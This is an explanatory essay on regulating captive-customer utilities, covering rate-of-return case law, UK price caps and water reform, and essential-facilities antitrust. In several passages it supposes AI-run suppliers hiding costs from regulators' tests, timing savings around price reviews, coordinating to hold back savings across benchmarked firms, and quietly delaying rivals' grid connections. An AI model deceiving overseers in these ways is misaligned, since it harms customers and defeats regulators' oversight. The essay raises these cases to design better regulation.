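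The comparison with similar risks has lasted much better than the method of valuation. In another case the same year, Justice Brandeis proposed paying investors a return on the money they had prudently spent, which was recorded in the company's books, rather than on what it would cost to rebuild the plant. Regulators began adopting his approach in the 1930s, and the Federal Power Commission used a version of it against Hope.

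In *Hope*, the U.S. Supreme Court stopped requiring any particular formula for setting rates. Judges would look at the total effect of a rate order, and a company challenging it would have to show that the result was unjust. The return should be comparable with returns on investments of similar risk, and high enough to keep the company's finances sound and attract capital. The company in the case had little basis for claiming that its finances were in danger, since its owner had invested about $17 million in cash and other assets and had received more than $97 million in dividends.

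*Duquesne* tested how much spending a state could exclude from rates under this approach. In 1967, two Pennsylvania utilities joined a plan to build seven nuclear units. The partners cancelled four of them in 1980, after the oil embargo and the accident at Three Mile Island. The state commission found every decision prudent and let the utilities recover their spending over ten years. But a new state law barred charges for plant that was not used and useful, and Pennsylvania's highest court held that the law covered these costs.

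The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. Duquesne's $35 million loss was only about 1.9 percent of its rate base, and the commission had allowed it a 16.14 percent return on equity. Nobody had shown that the rates threatened the company's finances. But the Court warned that a state would raise serious constitutional questions if it switched arbitrarily between methods, so that investors bore the losses on bad projects but never received the gains on good ones.

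*Shedding Light on Duquesne* (Cudahy, 1991) discusses a footnote in which the Court suggested that a higher return on equity might make up for the risk of losing money on cancelled plants. The Court only presumed that Pennsylvania's commission had made this adjustment. If the commission had, customers were already paying for that risk, and charging them for the cancelled plants as well would have made them pay twice.

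These decisions leave commissions wide discretion to cut excessive prices. The Constitution protects investors from rates set too low, while customers' protection from high rates comes mainly from statutes requiring "just and reasonable" rates, which a legislature can amend. The constitutional protection would apply as fully to a company owned by digital minds as to one owned by a pension fund.

### Over-investment, waste and delay

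The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson made the best-known criticism of cost-based rates in a 1962 paper. If a commission allows a return above the company's cost of capital, the company can increase its profit by building more. Suppose shareholders would accept a return of 8 percent but receive 10. Each additional $100 million of plant, half financed by equity, would give them about $1 million a year more than they need. The company might then replace a substation when a cheaper repair would do.

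One remedy is to set the return at the true cost of capital, but a commission can only estimate that cost, and the company may neglect its network if the estimate is too low. Defenders of regulation reply that the theory exaggerates the problem. Averch and Johnson assumed that prices followed costs continuously and that regulators accepted every cost, whereas real commissions leave rates unchanged for years and can reject wasteful projects. The evidence is mixed. Joskow and Schmalensee cite several studies that found a bias towards capital and one that did not. All of these studies examined generation or companies that combined generation with delivery.

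Some critics think the bias matters most when a utility chooses between owning equipment and buying a service. It earns a return on equipment it owns, but it often passes the price of a service on to customers and earns nothing. This version of the criticism is more convincing because it does not depend on rates following costs every day and because it describes a decision managers regularly make.

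Waste is a broader problem than over-investment. Managers have little reason to look for savings if customers receive all of them. According to Joskow and Schmalensee, power plants became more efficient after states moved them from regulated rates to competition. That is good evidence that cost-based regulation had allowed waste, but competition is not an option for the local wires.

Regulatory lag, the delay between rate cases, restores some of the pressure to cut costs. If the company in the example cuts its spending on wages and repairs by $10 million a year, rates stay the same until the next case. Until then, shareholders keep $7.9 million a year after tax, and their return rises from 10 percent to about 11.6 percent. The economist Alfred Kahn argued in 1971 that this made lag an advantage of regulation. The rewards could last a long time. In an early study by Joskow, about a third of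 the utilities had no formal rate review between 1958 and 1972, and another third had only one.

Lag costs customers money because the utility usually decides when to file. It can request higher rates as soon as its costs rise and hold off filing when they fall. A commission with enough staff can limit this by opening cases itself. Lag also gives the utility no reward for saving on costs that pass straight through to customers. If the company cut its fuel bill by $10 million, customers would normally receive all the savings, so its managers would have little to gain by bargaining harder with suppliers.

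NARUC gives a similar warning about riders, which are surcharges that recover particular costs between rate cases. Riders help a company replace old pipes sooner, but they can weaken its incentive to control spending. Some states go further and adjust rates every year to match nearly all of the utility's actual costs. Alabama Power had a plan like this that ran unchanged from 1982 to 2013. It avoided the expense of repeated rate cases but removed most of the reward for keeping costs down.

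### Buying from a sister company

Hope was a subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey, and so were three of the five companies that bought its gas. Cleveland's complaint was about what one Standard Oil company charged another. The two largest sister companies were paying 36.5 and 35.5 cents per thousand cubic feet, while the two outside buyers paid 31.5. The order capped all four prices at between 28.5 and 29.5 cents, which suggests that differences in the cost of supply explained little of the earlier gap.

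A state commission could have examined the Ohio company's accounts without finding anything wrong, because the company had paid 36.5 cents. The profit was in the sister company's accounts, in another state. Congress passed the Natural Gas Act in 1938 partly because state commissions had found it difficult or impossible to find out what interstate pipelines' gas really cost.

Rules on affiliate transactions address this problem. For goods and services other than power, FERC requires a utility with captive customers to charge a sister company the higher of the utility's own cost and the market price, and forbids it to pay a sister company more than the market price. Many states are stricter about purchases and let the utility pay only the sister company's cost or the market price, whichever is lower.

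Sales of property between affiliates need a rule too, because a utility could inflate its rate base by buying a plant from a sister company at a high price. Utilities once traded assets back and forth for this purpose. In one case, a subsidiary had passed gas properties to another at a marked-up value. The commission counted the properties at their cost to the first subsidiary, because the group had invested nothing more, and the U.S. Supreme Court approved this treatment in 1945.

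Now suppose that an AI developer owns the electricity company in the example, and that computing and AI services have replaced fuel as the company's largest operating cost. The developer charges the company $100 million a year for services that cost $70 million to provide, including a normal profit, so customers pay $30 million a year too much. This is the same as adding about 4.7 percentage points to the return on equity, but the return in the commission's order would still be 10 percent. The usual bias against buying services would also reverse, because the owner would profit from every service the company bought from it.

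The filing in such a case would have to identify the affiliate, the contract and any competing offers. The test year would be harder to choose if the price of computing changed quickly. If the commission based rates on last year's prices, the supplier would keep the savings from any price drop until the next case. If the commission let the supplier pass its current computing costs directly to customers, they would benefit from the drop sooner, but the supplier would have no reason to stop buying from an expensive affiliate.

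The commission would need discovery of the developer's own books. It could secure this in advance by making access a condition of the supplier's licence or of the commission's approval of the contract. Intervenors could also provide evidence. A rival AI firm willing to do the same work for $75 million would give the commission better evidence than most experts, provided that the supplier could switch.

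Standard computing has a market price, but a model built to run one company's network may have no other buyer. The commission would then have to work from cost, and the developer might have trained the model once for thousands of customers. If training cost $1 billion and the utility accounted for 1 percent of the use, its share would be $10 million. The developer might claim more because the utility needed greater reliability. As with the wires, no single division would be correct, and commissioners would have to settle on a reasonable one.

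A supplier run entirely by AI might have no manager to explain at the hearing why it chose its affiliate. The commission could instead require the supplier to preserve the AI system and the information it used, so that experts could rerun the decision with different bids, which they cannot do with a human manager. Experts would still need to interpret the results, because the system could make the same bad choice every time and the supplier might hide costs from the tests. To apply the used-and-useful test, the commission would need to separate processors kept ready for emergencies from those that were simply idle or working for the parent's other customers.

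The order could then allow $70 million instead of $100 million. If the commission was right, an appeal under *Hope* would probably fail, since the group would still recover its costs and a normal return. If the services had really cost $100 million, the same order would cut the return on equity from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent.

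## The case for price caps

Regulatory lag rewards a firm for cutting its costs, but under cost-of-service regulation the firm can usually end the lag when it likes by filing for higher rates. A price cap fixes the lag in advance by setting a ceiling that moves by a formula for several years, regardless of the firm's own costs. The firm keeps what it saves until the regulator resets the ceiling. Customers then get a lower price, reflecting savings the firm might never have made otherwise.

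### Littlechild's argument

In 1982 the British government announced that it would sell British Telecom (BT), the state telephone company. Officials wanted to limit BT's rate of return. Alan Walters, the prime minister's economic adviser, said this had worked badly in the United States and instead proposed a profits levy linked to output. Ministers asked Stephen Littlechild, an economist at the University of Birmingham, to judge the two plans.

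He rejected both. In *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, Littlechild (2024) recalls that his first draft ended there. With little time left, he added another option to his report, *Regulation of British Telecommunications' Profitability* (1983). The regulator would limit BT's prices but not its profits. Charges for services where BT would not soon face competition, such as line rentals and local calls, could rise each year by inflation minus a figure X. He adapted the idea from a bond that BT's own financial advisers had proposed, which made it hard for BT to object.

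Littlechild's cap would let BT keep all its savings until the next reset, which a limit on profits would not. He also expected the cap to be cheaper and less intrusive, since nobody would have to decide what return BT deserved. The government and BT took about 15 months to bargain over X, though he had expected a few weeks. The Treasury wanted at least 3 percent and perhaps as much as 7.5, BT wanted 1 at most, and they settled on 3 after extending the cap to long-distance calls.

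The case for price caps is weaker for captive customers. Littlechild and his colleague Michael Beesley wrote the same year that a cap "'holds the fort' until competition arrives" and is inappropriate where nobody expects competition. Water is such a case, because nobody expects competing mains. Littlechild still recommended a cap for water in 1986 because he thought it simpler than controlling profits and less likely to encourage waste. That argument is reasonable, but a water cap has no end date, so a regulator has to keep choosing new values of X.

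### Five years under a cap

The formula is

new price = old price × (1 + inflation − X)

With inflation at 3 percent and X at 2 percent, the price rises 1 percent a year, and a price of 100 reaches 105.1 after five years. Suppose the firm's unit cost starts at 95. If the regulator forecast correctly, the cost also rises 1 percent a year, to 99.8, and the margin stays close to 5. The table shows what happens if the cost falls instead.

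| Year | Capped price | Cost falling 4% a year | Margin | Cost falling 30% a year | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 95.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 101.0 | 91.2 | 9.8 | 66.5 | 34.5 |
| 2 | 102.0 | 87.6 | 14.5 | 46.6 | 55.5 |
| 3 | 103.0 | 84.0 | 19.0 | 32.6 | 70.4 |
| 4 | 104.1 | 80.7 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 81.3 |
| 5 | 105.1 | 77.5 | 27.6 | 16.0 | 89.1 |

A defender of price caps would welcome the 4 percent case. The firm earns a margin of nearly 28 in the final year, but the regulator can then cut the price towards 77, and customers benefit for as long as the saving lasts.

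The 30 percent case is much harder to defend. An AI-run supplier that cut its costs this fast would charge 105 for something that cost it 16. Over the five years, a customer who bought one unit a year would pay a total of 331 above cost, against 94 in the slower case. The regulator would have needed an X of 33 percent to make the price fall as fast as the cost, and would never have chosen that figure if it based X on ordinary productivity growth.

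Few networks could cut their whole unit cost this quickly, because AI does not reduce the cost of pipes already laid. If AI could take over work that accounted for only 20 of the 95, and the cost of that work fell by 30 percent a year while the rest rose by 1 percent, the unit cost would be about 82 after five years and the margin about 23. A cap is therefore less dangerous for a water network than for a service whose costs are mostly labour and computing.

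Critics saw the problem at the start. In Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, an MP named Eggar asked whether the formula assumed that BT's equipment would not become much cheaper, and whether there should be reserve powers to step in. One answer is to pass some costs straight through to customers. The World Bank's *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?* reports that British Gas's cap did this for the gas the company bought, which made up nearly half its costs. When gas became cheaper, customers benefited at once. A regulator could treat an AI-run supplier's computing bill the same way, but the supplier would have as little reason to economise on computing as American utilities have on fuel.

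Another answer is to share unexpected profits with customers. If they received half of any margin above 5, they would get back about 42 in the fifth year of the extreme case, but the firm would have half as much incentive to make the saving.

### The reset and the ratchet

At the end of each period, the regulator studies the firm's plans, estimates what an efficient firm would spend, and sets a new cap. Beesley and Littlechild concluded in *The Regulation of Privatized Monopolies in the United Kingdom* (1989) that this process left more room for bargaining than the American system.

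As Britain's electricity regulator, Littlechild had to reset caps in 1994 for the twelve regional companies that owned the local wires in England and Wales. Their plans implied that prices, on average, need not fall in real terms. He replied with cost assumptions so low that they implied immediate cuts of 24 to 40 percent. He knew he could not justify all of these assumptions, but he wanted the companies to have to argue him out of them. He finally proposed cuts of 11, 14 or 17 percent, depending on the company, followed by an X of 2 percent. All twelve accepted, and their share prices rose.

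Six months later one of the regional companies, Northern Electric, offered its shareholders a package worth £560 million while fighting a takeover. Newspapers concluded that the companies had fooled the regulator, and several called for him to resign. He thought his forecasts had been about right and that the real complaint was about profits from the previous, looser cap. He nevertheless reopened the review in March 1995, before the new caps had begun, and tightened the caps. The regional companies' shares fell 20 percent on the announcement.

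His case shows why it is hard for a regulator to keep a promise to leave a cap alone. Investors will not pay for long-term savings if they expect the regulator to take the profits early, but voters will not tolerate very large profits from a necessity for long. An AI-run supplier with a margin of 89 would test that promise far more severely than Northern Electric did.

Resets also create the ratchet problem, in which a firm hides savings before a review because revealing them would bring a tighter cap. Suppose a firm finds a way to save £10 million a year. It keeps £50 million if it acts in the first year of a five-year cap, but only £10 million if it acts in the last year, because the regulator then lowers the price. A firm that finds the saving late in the cap therefore does better to wait until the new one has started.

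A regulator can remove the firm's reason to delay savings by letting it keep each one for five years, no matter when it makes them. The firm can still exaggerate its forecasts to earn an information rent, which is the profit it keeps because the regulator cannot observe its true costs. An AI-run supplier could time thousands of small savings around a review, and there might be no engineer to report it.

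The regulator must also decide how quickly to lower the price. BT's first regulator let high profits shrink gradually over the next period, while Littlechild cut electricity prices at once. In the 30 percent example, suppose the supplier's cost stops falling at 16 and the regulator considers 21 a fair price. Lowering the price in five equal yearly steps would cost a customer who buys one unit a year 168 more than lowering it immediately. The reward from a gradual reduction, which is modest for an ordinary firm, is enormous for this supplier.

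### Cuts in quality

A firm under a price cap can also save money by giving customers less, such as by answering fewer calls or putting off replacing a main, and keep what it saves. Foreman-Peck, in *The Impact of Privatisation and Liberalisation upon British Telecom*, reports that public concern about telephone services peaked in 1987, three years after BT's sale. The share of customers who rated BT's service as efficient fell from its 1983 level of eight in ten. Privatisation and new competition arrived along with the cap, so the cap may not have been the cause.

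Regulators respond with service targets, which tie money to results such as leaks, supply interruptions and flooded homes. The size of the penalty affects whether a company fixes the problem. If a leak does £5,000 of harm and costs £3,000 to repair, a company facing a £2,000 penalty saves money by leaving the leak, but a £5,000 penalty makes the repair worthwhile.

Targets work best for failures that somebody can count soon after they happen. They work much less well for maintenance, since a neglected main may carry water for another ten years before it bursts. Targets also rely on honest measurement. In *Reforming the water sector* (2026), the UK House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee asks for better checks on the data that water companies supply about themselves.

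### Comparing similar firms

Under yardstick competition, the regulator bases each firm's price on what similar firms spend. If three comparable water companies spend 80, 84 and 88 per unit, the regulator can cap a fourth company's price at 84. The fourth company's own costs no longer affect its cap, so it gains nothing by hiding savings or inflating costs.

Littlechild had this in mind when he suggested a single X for all ten regional water authorities. The government thought their costs and investment needs differed too much and set ten separate limits. The electricity companies later made the same objection. Each had statistics to show that its territory was unusually expensive to serve, and one used the number of criminal convictions per head to explain its costs. With only twelve firms to compare, a company could usually find some factor that made it look efficient. Littlechild trusted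 his calculations only enough to sort the companies into three bands.

For AI-run suppliers, yardstick competition has a big advantage over a fixed X, because the benchmark falls when AI cuts costs across the industry and nobody has to predict by how much. But the firms being compared must make their decisions independently. If one developer's system ran all twelve, it could hold back savings at every firm and the comparison would look normal. A regulator that wanted to keep the method would have to require several developers, or keep at least a few suppliers under human management.

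### RIIO and building blocks

Littlechild's simple formula became more complicated. For the 1994 review, his colleague Geoff Horton added together operating costs, depreciation and a return on past investment, much as an American commission does to find a revenue requirement. Horton used the regulator's forecast of efficient costs, whereas an American commission usually starts from the costs in the company's accounts. Ofwat, the economic regulator of water in England and Wales, adopted a similar method in 1998. Australian regulators also adopted the method, which became known as the building-block model.

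In 2013 Ofgem, the energy regulator, began replacing RPI − X for energy networks with RIIO, short for "revenue = incentives + innovation + outputs". Ofgem sets an allowed revenue for each network company, adjusts it for service results, and splits any overspending or underspending between the company and its customers. It funds some trials of new technology separately. The first RIIO controls lasted eight years, to give companies longer to profit from their savings. Ofgem went back to five years in the second round, after many companies had earned more than it expected.

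For these reasons, the system has lost much of its original appeal. Littlechild cites an estimate that the second round of controls, which were due to last five years, took at least five years to prepare. His own 1994 review took about ten months, and he estimated that the cuts it proposed were worth more than £2.5 billion to customers over five years. Networks now need much more money for new lines. Ofgem's current control for gas networks and high-voltage electricity lines, which runs from 2026 to 2031, initially allowed about £28 billion of spending. Ofgem expected it to add about £108 a year to household bills by 2031, or about £30 after the savings it should bring.

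### The record in water

Water prices were meant to rise from the start. When the government sold the ten water authorities in 1989, it capped their annual price increases at inflation plus K, which ranged from 3 to 7 percent for the first five years. The National Audit Office (2002) attributes this form of the cap to the industry's heavy investment programmes. By 1994 most of the companies were earning real returns of around 13 percent, and Ofwat planned to reduce these to 6 or 7 percent over ten years.

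Service has improved in some ways. According to the Environment Agency's *Regulators publish first joint report on water industry performance*, 99.97 percent of drinking-water tests met the required standard, companies had cut sewer flooding inside homes and businesses by 43 percent in recent years, and leakage had fallen over the long term. But there were 2,991 pollution incidents in England and Wales in 2025, 84 of them serious. The agency gave the companies 16 of a possible 36 stars for environmental performance, fewer than the year before. This pattern fits the theory fairly well, since companies did better on failures that customers notice at home than on sewage in rivers.

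Ofwat's latest price review covers 2025 to 2030. Mondaq's *'A New Vision For Water'* puts investment for the period at £104 billion, the most in the industry's history. Ofwat expected average bills to rise by 36 percent over the five years, before inflation. The increase is larger in some places. The mayor of West Yorkshire said bills there would go up by more than 40 percent, according to News Anyway's *Government creates eight regional water councils to give communities say over investment* (2026). The consumer body CCW reported in September 2026 that anger and confusion about bills had led to the largest increase in complaints it had ever seen.

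Five companies thought the increases too small and appealed to the Competition and Markets Authority. In October 2025, the authority provisionally allowed them £556 million, about a fifth of the extra £2.7 billion they had asked for.

### Thames Water

The government sold the water companies almost free of debt. Their owners then had a strong reason to borrow, because Ofwat set returns as if each company borrowed a moderate amount. Suppose a company has £100 million of assets, its prices leave £6 million a year for lenders and shareholders, and lenders charge 4 percent. If it borrows £50 million, shareholders receive £4 million on their £50 million, or 8 percent. If it borrows £80 million, they receive £2.8 million on their £20 million, or 14 percent. But a £3 million overspend would leave shareholders with £1 million in the first case and a loss in the second.

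Thames Water, which has about 16 million customers and owes around £20 billion, is the extreme case. Reuters' *Thames Water creditors propose 'golden share' to avoid nationalization* (2026) says successive owners failed to invest enough in the company's ageing network. A rescue by the American investment firm KKR collapsed in 2025.

More than 100 of Thames Water's lenders now want to take it over. Under the revised terms reported in LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing*, they would put in £3.5 billion of new equity, lend more than £6.5 billion and write off £6.4 billion of what they are owed. They would also set aside £1.47 billion to fix the company's problems, and in return regulators would temporarily waive some performance penalties. Ofwat was still reviewing the offer in late 2026, and emergency loans were due to keep the company running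 until autumn 2027.

The request to waive penalties shows the limit of service targets, because Thames would need the same money to pay the penalties and to stop the pollution. Regulators may push the company into special administration if they insist on the penalties, but waiving them would show other companies that enough debt can win leniency. It would have been better to limit borrowing decades earlier.

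The government plans to abolish Ofwat. Mondaq's *Water Sector Reforms* describes the January 2026 plan to merge Ofwat's work with the water duties of the environmental and drinking-water regulators. The new body would keep five-year price reviews but have a dedicated team watching each company, and the government would change how appeals work. This moves away from Littlechild's light-touch regulation towards constant supervision. The MPs on the environment committee tentatively supported the merger but worried that companies would capture the new regulator.

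The merger needs a new law, which ministers had not introduced by 2 December 2026, according to the Liberal Democrats' *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*. Business Quarter's *Water Bill widens state ownership options* (2026) reports that the bill would also remove limits, all below 3 percent, on government shareholdings in the large water companies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called nationalisation the best solution for Thames, but UA.News' *Details of England's water sector reform expected in 2027* says he does not intend to nationalise the whole industry, a step the government thinks would cost £100 billion.

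### The household energy cap

Britain also caps what retailers charge households for gas and electricity, but this cap works differently. It applies to customers on default tariffs, many of whom could switch to another retailer but have not. Ofgem recalculates the cap every three months, so it follows costs closely. Households therefore get little protection when wholesale prices rise, and retailers cannot collect five years of savings when they fall.

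Ofgem's *Energy price cap to rise by 26% from January 2027* puts the typical annual bill under the new cap at £2,166, up from £1,723. The cap covers about 20 million households. It limits the charge per unit and the daily standing charge, so a household that uses more energy than is typical pays more. News Anyway's *Energy price cap to rise 26 per cent to £2,166* (2026) reports Ofgem's explanation that wholesale gas prices had roughly tripled since the start of a conflict in the Middle East. A cap cannot prevent such a rise in costs.

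In 2021 the cap changed only every six months. Wholesale prices rose several times over in the second half of the year, but retailers had to keep selling at a price based on the old costs. Retailers that had bought their energy in advance could cope, but many small firms had not, and they had little capital to absorb the losses. Nearly thirty retailers failed in 2021 and 2022, and Ofgem moved most of their customers, several million households, to other companies. Bulb had about 1.5 million customers, too many to move at once, so it went into special administration. That was still the only use of the procedure when Thames Water's lenders made a rescue offer that preceded their "best and final" one, according to City AM's *Thames Water creditors offer 'best and final' rescue funding deal*.

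Households also paid for the rescue, with an official estimate in 2022 putting the cost of the failures at about £94 per household, excluding Bulb. The cap had delayed the price rise, but the households it protected later paid some of the cost of that delay. When the cap rose to reflect costs in August 2022, Ofgem announced a typical bill of £3,549, and the government subsidised every unit of energy.

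Ofgem now requires retailers to have stronger finances. The three-month updates also make failures less likely because retailers can pass on higher costs sooner, but households have less time to prepare for them. In January 2027 households will face the whole 26 percent increase at once, with £100 from the government towards the bill.

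## The case for forced access: essential facilities in antitrust law

Rate regulation and price caps control what a captive customer's only supplier charges, while forced access is meant to give the customer a second supplier. This can work in electricity because rival generators can share one set of wires.

Suppose a company spends 5 cents generating each kilowatt-hour and 5 cents delivering it, and charges households 20 cents. If a rival with the same generating costs could use the company's wires for 5 cents, it could charge 15 cents and still make a profit of 5 cents. The company would have to match that price, and with enough rivals the price would fall towards 10 cents. Officials would still have to work out what the wires cost, but competition would set the price of generation.

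American courts developed this idea under the Sherman Act, the 1890 law that forbids firms to restrain trade or monopolise it.

### From bridges to power lines

By 1912 some two dozen railways met at St. Louis, and none could practically cross the Mississippi there without using the bridges and yards of the Terminal Railroad Association. Fourteen railways owned the association, and they admitted a newcomer only if all of them agreed. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association*, the Supreme Court held the arrangement illegal. Splitting up the bridges would not have made it easier for railways to cross the river, so the Court let the association continue if it allowed any railway to become an owner on equal terms and let those that did not want to buy a share use the facilities for a reasonable charge.

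*Gamco v. Providence Fruit & Produce Building* (1952) applied similar reasoning to a produce market. Produce dealers in Providence, Rhode Island, controlled a railside building where buyers came for fruit and vegetables. They refused to keep one dealer, Gamco, as a tenant after it allied itself with a Boston firm, and argued that it could trade elsewhere. A federal appeals court disagreed, because only that building brought the buyers and the railway together. Anywhere else, Gamco would have had to pay for trucks and attract its own customers. The court treated this serious cost disadvantage as enough, without asking whether another site was impossible.

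*Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1973, concerned a company that sold electricity to households in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. Some of the towns wanted to take over the service when the company's franchises expired. The trial court found that Otter Tail had tried to stop them, mainly by refusing to sell them wholesale power or to "wheel" (carry) power they had bought from someone else. The Supreme Court upheld the finding of monopolisation.

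A town could support only one set of local wires, so its government was competing to replace Otter Tail. The doctrine came closest to protecting captive customers directly in *Otter Tail*, because the rival was their own town. They would still have had only one supplier, but they could have voted out the people who ran it.

### The four-part test

Courts now usually state the doctrine in the form that a federal appeals court gave it in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983). MCI sold long-distance calls and needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers' telephones. The court said that a plaintiff must prove four things:

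1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide access.

None of these depends on who owns the facility or makes its decisions. The test would apply to AI systems that owned an electricity grid, a water main or a grain port in the same way as to AT&T, but a rival would face different difficulties with each facility.

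A solar farm that wanted to sell power to a town's households could easily show that it needed the existing grid. It would be harder to prove that the grid's owner had denied it access, because the owner might delay the connection without ever refusing it. The owner could ask for another engineering study, or answer the solar farm's requests a few days later than those from its own plants. An AI-run owner could do this to thousands of requests and give a plausible reason each time. The best evidence would probably be a comparison of how long the owner took to connect its own plants and how long it took to connect everyone else's.

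Nobody would build a second water main, so the argument would be about whether sharing the existing one is feasible. A rival's water mixes with the owner's, and a contaminated supply would reach everyone. Access is easier when the pipe carries untreated water to one industrial customer. Albion Water, a small British supplier, asked to send such water to a paper mill through a pipe owned by Dŵr Cymru, the Welsh water company. In decisions of 2006 and 2008, a competition tribunal found that Dŵr Cymru's charge for using the pipe was excessive and left Albion no margin. The case took years and concerned only one mill, so it is a weak model for supplying a city.

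**The grain port.** An importer shut out of a region's only deep-water port might be able to use another one 300 kilometres away. The *Gamco* court would probably have considered the extra trucking enough of a burden to require access, but a court today might decide that the nearer port isn't essential because the distant one is available. If ships were already waiting for the berth, the importer couldn't demand new capacity, but a court could order the owner to give the importer a fair place in the queue. Of the three facilities, the port is the best candidate for an antitrust claim because it is the least likely to have a regulator that already controls access.

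### The price of access

Suppose the court orders the owner in the opening example to open its wires but lets it choose the charge. The owner charges 15 cents for delivery that costs it 5 cents. The rival spends another 5 cents on generation and has to sell at 20, so households pay what they paid before. Access does very little for them if the owner sets the price, but a judge who sets it has to do much of the work of a rate case without a commission's staff.

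In *Essential Facilities: An Epithet in Need of Limiting Principles* (1989), Harvard antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda argued that courts should compel sharing only when it was likely to lower prices, raise output or encourage innovation. He thought a plaintiff that would merely take over part of the monopolist's profit should lose, and that judges should not impose any duty they could not explain or reasonably supervise.

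The U.S. Supreme Court quoted him with approval in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). Verizon owned New York's local telephone network, and a 1996 law required it to share the network with competitors. In 1999 those competitors complained that Verizon was leaving many of their customers' orders unfilled. Regulators made it pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T, one of the competitors, then sued Verizon for monopolisation.

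Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, gave three reasons for generally letting a firm refuse to help its rivals. Forced sharing may discourage both sides from building new facilities. It makes judges set prices and quantities, a task they are badly equipped for. It also makes competitors negotiate, which may help them collude. He distinguished *Otter Tail*, where the company already sold the service it was withholding, from Verizon's case, where the sharing law had created a service that nobody had sold before.

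Scalia also wrote that charging a monopoly price is lawful by itself, since the opportunity to do so, "at least for a short period", leads firms to take risks and innovate. This is reasonable for a new drug or a better phone, but a water company can keep its monopoly for a century without inventing anything. The argument about investment is also weaker for a network that customers have already paid for through regulated rates.

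The Court had never endorsed the essential-facilities doctrine, and it neither accepted nor rejected it here. It held that the claim would fail anyway, because the doctrine serves no purpose where access already exists. It quoted an antitrust treatise that says courts should deny these claims when a government agency has effective power to compel sharing and regulate its terms. This is a large exception for power and water, since those industries are the most likely to have such an agency.

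### The price squeeze

An owner that has to deal with its rivals can still shut them out through its prices. In antitrust law, a price squeeze occurs when the owner sets its wholesale price so high and its retail price so low that a rival has no margin. For example, a grid owner might charge rivals 8 cents a unit for delivery and sell delivered power to households for 12 cents. An equally efficient rival spends 8 cents on delivery and 5 cents on generation, so it loses 1 cent on every unit. The owner's costs total 10 cents, so it makes 2 cents.

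An older American rule, from a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, might have required a monopolist to leave its rivals a fair margin. The Supreme Court abandoned that standard in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), as WilmerHale's *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* explains. The plaintiffs sold internet access over AT&T's telephone lines, and all nine justices ruled against them, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pacific Bell Telephone Co., dba AT&T California v. linkLine Communications*. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Rejects Antitrust ‘Price Squeeze’ Claim* quotes Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning that the gap between wholesale and retail prices cannot make them unlawful if each is lawful on its own.

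The grid owner in the example would therefore win in an American court, unless the rival could show that antitrust law required the owner to sell delivery. The owner's retail price of 12 is not predatory either, because it is above cost. The ruling makes some sense, because the easiest way for the owner to avoid a squeeze would be to raise the household price to 13. But the owner could also avoid one by lowering its delivery charge, and the ruling gives it no reason to do so.

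Four of the nine justices were less hostile to price-squeeze claims. Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Rejects Price Squeeze Claim in Pacific Bell v. linkLine* quotes Justice Breyer's separate opinion, in which he wrote that such claims have their "natural home" in government suits against monopolies built by excluding competitors.

### Reviving the doctrine

Critics of these decisions think the Court worried too much about monopolists' incentives and too little about what monopolists do to their rivals. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) faults the Court for deferring to a monopolist's choice of whom to deal with and for leaving lower courts little role in enforcement. In 2020 the Democratic staff of a House antitrust subcommittee recommended that Congress consider overriding *Trinko* and *linkLine* by statute.

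The best reply to Areeda from the doctrine's defenders is that judges don't always need to invent a price. The St. Louis railways already charged each other for the bridges, and Otter Tail already carried power for some customers. Where an owner supplies its own affiliate, a court can order it to offer rivals the same terms. This remedy works less well if the affiliate's payments only move money within one company. A charge of 15 cents would ruin an independent generator, but an affiliate could record it as a loss while the parent company collected it as profit.

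Other reformers would skip antitrust litigation and regulate AI firms in some of the ways governments regulate utilities, as Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into layers, such as chips, cloud computing and models, and would require equal service and open access where a few firms dominate. They would also bar some firms from competing with their own customers and have governments offer public alternatives.

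These proposals matter to captive customers because a human-run water company may come to depend on one AI developer. If the developer also owned water companies, it could give them better software and let the independent company fall behind. An equal-service rule would address that. An antitrust claim would be harder to win, because several developers sell comparable models and a court would be reluctant to call any one of them essential. The computing capacity or grid connection needed to run the models is a more likely bottleneck.

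Separating the wires from generation is easier to enforce than a duty to serve all generators equally. A company that owns only wires earns nothing by favouring one generator, so nobody has to check how quickly it answers each request. It can still overcharge everyone equally, so a regulator must oversee its prices.

### A regulator that acts too late

The rule that a regulator's power to order access defeats a claim is less absolute than *Trinko* suggested. In *NTE Carolinas II LLC v. Duke Energy Carolinas LLC* (2024), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the Carolinas, considered a case involving a utility with around 90 percent of the wholesale power market. NTE, an independent generator, planned a plant at Reidsville and hoped to supply the city of Fayetteville, which could leave Duke in 2024. In internal reports, Duke estimated its own price at about $60 to $65 per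 megawatt-hour and NTE's at $40 to $45.

Duke offered Fayetteville a discount for the years before the city could leave, if it stayed afterwards. NTE's expert illustrated the effect with these prices, in dollars per kilowatt of capacity per month.

| | 2021–2023 | 2024–2032 | Twelve-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's old contract | 9.64 | 9.64 | 9.64 |
| Leaving for NTE in 2024 | 9.64 | 6.65 | 7.40 |
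| Duke's new offer | 7.14 | 7.37 | 7.31 |

NTE's price was lower in every year for which it could compete, but Duke's offer cost less overall. To match it, NTE would have had to charge about 6.54 from 2024, or 11 percent less than Duke. Duke also agreed to pay four times as much for power from a plant that Fayetteville owned. Duke assumed in its planning documents that it could shift about $40 million of fixed costs to its other wholesale and retail customers, so captive customers would help pay to keep Fayetteville, which could switch suppliers.

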